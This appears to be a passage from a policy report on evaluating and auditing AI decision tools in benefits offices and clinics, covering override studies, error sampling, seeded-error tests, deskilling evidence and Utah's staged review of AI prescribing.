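A trial can be much smaller if it measures a more common outcome. Before allowing for clustering, detecting a fall in diagnostic errors from 35% to 29% takes only about 950 patients per arm. But that trial would measure experts' judgments of the notes, which can improve without any change in patients' health. A reasonable compromise is an outcome that is fairly common and closely tied to patients' health, such as whether patients received the right medicine.

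A large trial may also finish after its tool is out of date. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and much better models were available by the time the results appeared. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to AI because they are slow and assume that the tool stays the same. They recommend borrowing from adaptive trials, which can change as results come in.

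Their objection applies more to accuracy figures, which a new model can quickly make obsolete, than to findings about how clinicians respond to advice. Clinicians who ignored good advice from GPT-4o won't necessarily follow better advice from its successor. After a change of model, an organisation can repeat the benchmark, the seeded-error test and a short silent run within weeks. It needs a new trial mainly if the new model changes what staff see or how they respond.

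### When a service cannot randomise

Some services can't withhold a tool from a random group of staff, perhaps because everyone already uses it. They may still be able to measure whether overrides help if they assign clients to caseworkers more or less at random.

To estimate how overrides affect outcomes, evaluators can compare caseworkers who override the AI at different rates. Comparing overridden cases with the others doesn't work, because staff override the AI in unusual cases that might have turned out differently anyway. Suppose two caseworkers each see 1,000 similar jobseekers. One overrides the algorithm in 5% of cases and the other in 25%, and 400 of the first caseworker's clients find work compared with 380 of the second's. If the caseworkers differ only in how often they override, the 200 extra overrides led to 20 fewer clients finding work, or one for every ten overrides. With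 only two caseworkers the difference could be due to chance, so a real study needs hundreds of them.

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) used this approach at Sweden's public employment service. The service's algorithm estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months and recommended either searching independently or joining a programme such as job coaching or training. Caseworkers made the final decision and controlled places on the programmes, but not unemployment benefits. Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers, who overrode the algorithm 13.5% of the time on average.

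Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get. To check that the assignment of caseworkers was close to random, Rambjer tested whether a jobseeker's age, education and other characteristics predicted how often their caseworker overrode the algorithm in other cases. These characteristics did not predict the caseworker's override rate, although they strongly predicted the algorithm's score.

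The method also assumes that caseworkers affect clients' employment only through these decisions. This is plausible in Sweden, where private companies do the coaching and a separate unit monitors job searches. It would be less plausible in an office where caseworkers also help clients write applications, because caseworkers who override often may also give better or worse help.

Rambjer judged the decisions by two standards. The first was whether programme places went to the people most likely to stay unemployed without help. If they did, those left to search alone should find work at a high rate. Nobody can observe how people on a programme would have done without it, so Rambjer estimated this from caseworkers who sent hardly anyone to a programme. Some left up to 97% of their clients to search alone, and Rambjer extended the trend to 100% to get an estimate for everyone. By this standard,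 caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than the algorithm would have done with the same share of people left to search alone. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

The second standard was total employment. Compared with no overrides, overriding at the average rate reduced the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimated effect within 12 months was smaller and could have been due to chance. Overrides therefore worsened the allocation by both standards, even though the algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

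Some overrides still seem to have been sensible. When caseworkers rejected a recommendation for job search assistance because they thought the person would soon find work, those people found work 6.8 percentage points more often than the average jobseeker would have without help. An agency that banned all overrides would prevent these as well as the harmful ones.

Whether the other overrides were mistakes depends on the service's goal. Helping the people most at risk and creating the most jobs are different goals, because the person in greatest need may not gain the most from a programme. Overrides did badly by both standards. But both standards measure only employment, and Rambjer could follow people for little more than a year. A training course keeps people out of work while they attend, and its benefits may come later.

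Fairness is another possible goal, and by Rambjer's measure caseworkers improved it. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of native jobseekers, a wider gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers overrode some recommendations and narrowed the gap, mostly by giving more places to natives, so that the rates became 15.3% and 12.7%. As a result, employment fell among natives, and it did not clearly change among immigrants. Whether those overrides were errors depends on how much weight the agency gives to equal access relative to employment.

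## Checking overrides, errors and skills after launch

A trial tests one version of a tool, used by one group of staff on the cases that came up at the time. A good result can stop holding for at least four reasons, and each needs its own routine check.

| What changes | Example | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A vendor replaces the LLM behind a benefits chatbot | Rerun a saved set of test cases before staff see the new version |
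| The cases | A new law changes which income counts | Each month, compare the mix of cases and the tool's accuracy in each category with the trial's |
| How carefully staff check | Caseworkers stop opening the pay stub | Audit a random sample of decisions, including those where staff followed the advice |
| Unaided skill | Doctors miss more when the software is off | Have staff do a random share of cases without AI |

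The first routine works only if the organisation knows that the model has changed, so its contract should require the vendor to report any changes. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a public job-matching service in Barcelona that used a vendor's platform to find candidates. The agency had no access to the platform's matching rules or to any fairness tests the vendor had run. The gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a check in only one of those years would have been misleading about the other.

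### Auditing followed and overridden advice

Overrides are the obvious place to start an audit, because the software logs them and each one is a disagreement to investigate. But an audit of overrides alone will miss over-reliance, because when staff accept wrong advice, there is no override to review.

Suppose a benefits office's tool gives 1,000 pieces of advice in a month. Caseworkers follow 900 and override 100. The advice is wrong in 18 of the cases where they follow it and right in 60 of the cases where they override it. An auditor who reads only the overrides will find 60 mistakes, all of them under-reliance, and will probably tell staff to override less. The auditor will miss the 18 cases where staff followed wrong advice, and the new instruction may lead to more of them.

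The override rate alone does not show whether staff are overriding the right cases. If a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, staff will have a 10% override rate whether they override exactly those 100 or override 100 correct answers and accept every wrong one. A fall from 10% to 4% could mean that the vendor has improved the model or that staff have stopped checking. Even the low rate at which Kenyan clinicians fully followed red alerts was hard to interpret until physicians had reviewed the cases. A sudden change in the rate is still a good reason to look at some files.

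The auditor therefore needs a random sample of followed advice as well as a sample of overrides. For followed advice, the sample size depends on how rare the mistakes are:

- chance of finding at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(sample size)

In the example, 2% of the advice that staff followed was wrong. A random sample of 150 followed cases has a 1 − 0.98^150 = 95% chance of containing at least one such mistake. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives about the sample size needed for a 95% chance (3 ÷ 0.02 = 150).

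This assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. An auditor who recognises four in five needs to check about 186 cases for the same chance, and one who has already seen the AI's answer may recognise fewer mistakes.

Finding a mistake is much easier than measuring how common mistakes are. If the auditor finds three mistakes in 150 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%. Showing that the rate has doubled from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 followed cases from each period, by the formula used earlier for trials. At 150 cases a month, that is nearly eight months of audits for each period.

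A purely random sample may also contain too few of the most harmful decisions. If 90 of the 900 followed recommendations were refusals, a sample of 150 would include only about 15 of them. The office could instead draw 75 refusals and 75 approvals. If the auditor found three wrong refusals (4%) and one wrong approval (1.3%), weighting each rate by that group's share of the 900 cases would give an overall error rate of 1.6%. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 2.7%, which is too high because refusals make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the cases.

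### Planting errors in live work

A sample of 150 followed cases will contain only about three mistakes, too few to show how well staff check. Seeded errors let an organisation test staff on more mistakes, and it knows the right answers in advance. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of ordinary bags.

The safest method uses files that belong to nobody:

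1. The organisation copies a closed case, changes the personal details and adds a mistake that its tool has made before.
2. The copy goes into the normal work queue, with a block that stops the software from sending any notice, payment or order.
3. As soon as the staff member decides, the screen reveals that the case was a test and shows the right answer.
4. The organisation counts the time as work done, so that the test doesn't put anyone behind on their target.

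Planted test cases suit benefits files and scans that a radiologist reads remotely, but not a clinic, where a doctor would notice that there was no patient. The alternative there is to change the advice about a real patient and correct it before the doctor acts, which is hard to justify. The doctor may already have anchored on the wrong diagnosis and stopped asking useful questions, and if a slow system delays the correction, it could seriously harm the patient. Clinics can run the test in practice sessions instead, although staff will be more alert than usual.

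Suppose ten caseworkers each decide 60 cases a day, and one case in 200 is a test with wrong advice. The office gets 15 results a week, or 60 in four weeks. If staff catch 40 of the 60 errors, the catch rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 77%. That is precise enough to show that the team misses many errors, but not to judge one caseworker, who will have seen about six. The office should also include test cases with correct advice, as it should when it seeds errors in training.

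Staff may object that these tests are a trap. The objection has some force if managers run the tests in secret or use them for discipline. Telling staff beforehand that tests will happen, and reporting results only for whole teams, should answer much of it. Staff who don't have time to check every file can raise a more fundamental objection, that the test measures their workload rather than their diligence. They may well be right, in which case the office should respond to a poor result by changing the workload target.

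A third objection is that planted errors will make staff distrust a good tool. If only one case in 200 has a planted error, the effect is probably small, but the office can check whether staff reject correct advice more often after the tests begin.

### Whether staff lose skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths. They compared only the colonoscopies the doctors did without it. *Detection* here means finding at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

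| | Unassisted colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the six-point fall. The review calls the fall an early signal, because nobody randomised the doctors and the two periods may have differed in other ways. Patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, detection may already have been falling, and the doctors may have been busier. The number of unassisted procedures doesn't show whether they were busier, because the same doctors were also doing procedures with AI.

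Case mix can greatly affect detection rates. In a Norwegian trial (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*), doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having a check-up after an earlier growth or cancer, but in 30% of those who came because of symptoms. If adenoma rates in Poland differed as much between these groups, about 22 in every 100 patients would have had to move from the first group to the second to produce a six-point fall, which would be a large shift in a few months. The fall in Poland also remained after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.69). Case mix alone therefore seems an unlikely explanation, but workload remains a plausible one.

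The Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away.

| Growth of at least 5 mm found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Skill loss may therefore be temporary. In an earlier eye-tracking study they cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, which suggests how the loss could arise. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's box might keep scanning less of the screen for a while without it.

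The two results may not conflict. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Their results are also imprecise, with an odds ratio after AI of 0.93 and a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not get worse after the software arrived, but doctors normally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. A better design would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for six months, then test both groups without it at the same time.

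For the less experienced doctors, the more worrying possibility is that AI may have helped them find growths without improving their own skills. They found more while it was on, but their odds of finding a growth afterwards were about the same as before (odds ratio 1.03, adjusted for differences between the doctors). This result is also uncertain, because it isn't adjusted for changes in the patients they saw, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

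A hospital can check for skill loss by switching the software off for a random share of procedures and comparing detection rates in those procedures over time. It needs about 820 unassisted procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of picking up a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is feasible for a department but rarely for one doctor. If the software helps patients, those treated without it lose that benefit, so a hospital might prefer to test staff on recorded videos.

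These findings may not carry over to benefits staff, whose work depends less on spotting shapes and more on knowing rules and asking the right questions. Some concern is still justified because staff hired after launch will never have done the job without the tool, unlike the Allegheny County screeners who noticed faulty scores. Rules also change, and a caseworker who asks a chatbot each time may never learn the new ones.

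Many agencies would struggle to tell whether this was happening. The Barcelona service kept no record of why its analysts shortlisted someone or who they had passed over, and usually none of what happened to the candidates afterwards. Galdón-Clavell concludes that nobody can inspect those decisions in retrospect. The missing records would also hide any decline in the analysts' judgement. A benefits office could avoid this with little effort by testing caseworkers without the chatbot, using a short set of questions before launch and a different set of equal difficulty every six months, and reporting new recruits' results separately.

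Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if the tool is reliable and always available, but staff still need enough skill to recognise its mistakes and to take over when it stops working.

### Utah's staged oversight

Participants in the Geneva workshops run by Bjelogrlic and colleagues ranked human review of automated decisions as the most critical transparency feature (84%). In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions in a pilot. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that human review would loosen in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

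The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter process. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve every prescription. A company can apply to move on only after the AI and the physicians have agreed at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops". Hard stops are rules that make the AI block a case or hand it to a person, for example when a patient is under 18 or pregnant. Physicians then review decisions weekly after the fact, and later check at least 10% each month.

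Suppose the AI makes a serious error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, and the physicians recognise every error they see.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one serious error | Error rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | above 3% |
| 500 | 39% | above 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 95% | above 0.1% |

Finding no serious errors in 500 patients is therefore good evidence that such errors are not common, but it can't show that they are as rare as one in 1,000. The later sampling adds little. If the service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contains a serious error, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it.

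The 95% agreement rule doesn't solve this either. In 400 cases it permits 20 disagreements, which might all be about the choice between two similar creams or might include a dangerous prescription. The rule on hard stops addresses danger more directly, but it covers only dangers that somebody anticipated, and it depends on what patients report. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, neither the AI nor the two physicians will know about it.

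Most of the protection against rare errors comes from the pilot's narrow scope. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin. Patients can also ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. The same numbers would be much less reassuring if the AI were prescribing a drug that could kill someone.

Utah has already revised one such schedule. In its earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. With nearly 200 drugs on the list, 250 patients could mean little more than one renewal per drug. The office now requires 250 renewals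 within each group of medications before that group can advance.

Utah's medical board urged the Utah Department of Commerce to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The department (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That answer was reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to later phases, in which the AI can send a renewal straight to the pharmacist.

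The Doctronic agreement requires the company to report each month how often physicians agreed with the AI's refusals as well as its approvals. This requirement is worth copying because it gives patients whom the AI wrongly turned away some chance of appearing in the figures.

### When to pause a tool

An organisation should agree before launch on what would make it pause the tool, because afterwards people will have come to depend on it and may find reasons to delay a pause. It should also name someone who can pause the tool without asking the team that bought it.

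Some events are serious enough that a single one justifies a pause. In Utah, a company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. A benefits office could likewise go back to having staff review every case after one wrongful refusal that left a family without food, or when it finds that the tool is still using an old income limit.

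A few mistakes are normal, so auditors need a numerical limit for deciding when to pause use of the AI. Suppose an office accepts that 2% of the AI advice its staff follow will be wrong, and it audits 150 of those cases a month. It expects to find about three mistakes. If it pauses at seven or more, it will pause needlessly in about 3% of months while the error rate is still 2%.

| True rate of wrong advice among followed cases | Chance that one month's audit triggers a pause |
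|---|---|
| 2% | 3% |
| 4% | 39% |
| 6% | 80% |

With this limit, the office will usually detect a tripling of the rate within a month but will often miss a doubling. A second limit on the total over several months would help it detect slower changes. The office can also pause the tool only for the affected category, such as self-employment income, and keep using it for the rest. If the tool was helping, a pause loses that benefit, and it works only if enough staff can still do the job without the tool.

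Appeals and complaints can reveal problems that a random sample misses, but they can't measure how common those problems are. People who appeal have noticed a mistake and had the time and confidence to challenge it. Someone a chatbot wrongly discouraged from applying won't appear among them. A fall in complaints is therefore weak evidence that a tool has improved.

Appeals are most useful as leads to other errors. If a claimant wins an appeal because the tool misread irregular wages, the auditor should check whether the caseworker followed the tool's advice, then search for other files with irregular wages. The agency can correct any errors it finds without waiting for each person to appeal, sample more such cases in the next audit, and add the mistake to the test cases it runs on every new version of the tool.

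People also have to know they can complain. Under the draft Doctronic agreement, the company must tell patients, before the AI handles their request, that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. The Utah Office of AI Policy uses patients' first-hand accounts in its audits. A benefits agency could print the same information on the notice for every decision that involved the tool, along with a reference number that lets the auditor find the advice the caseworker saw.
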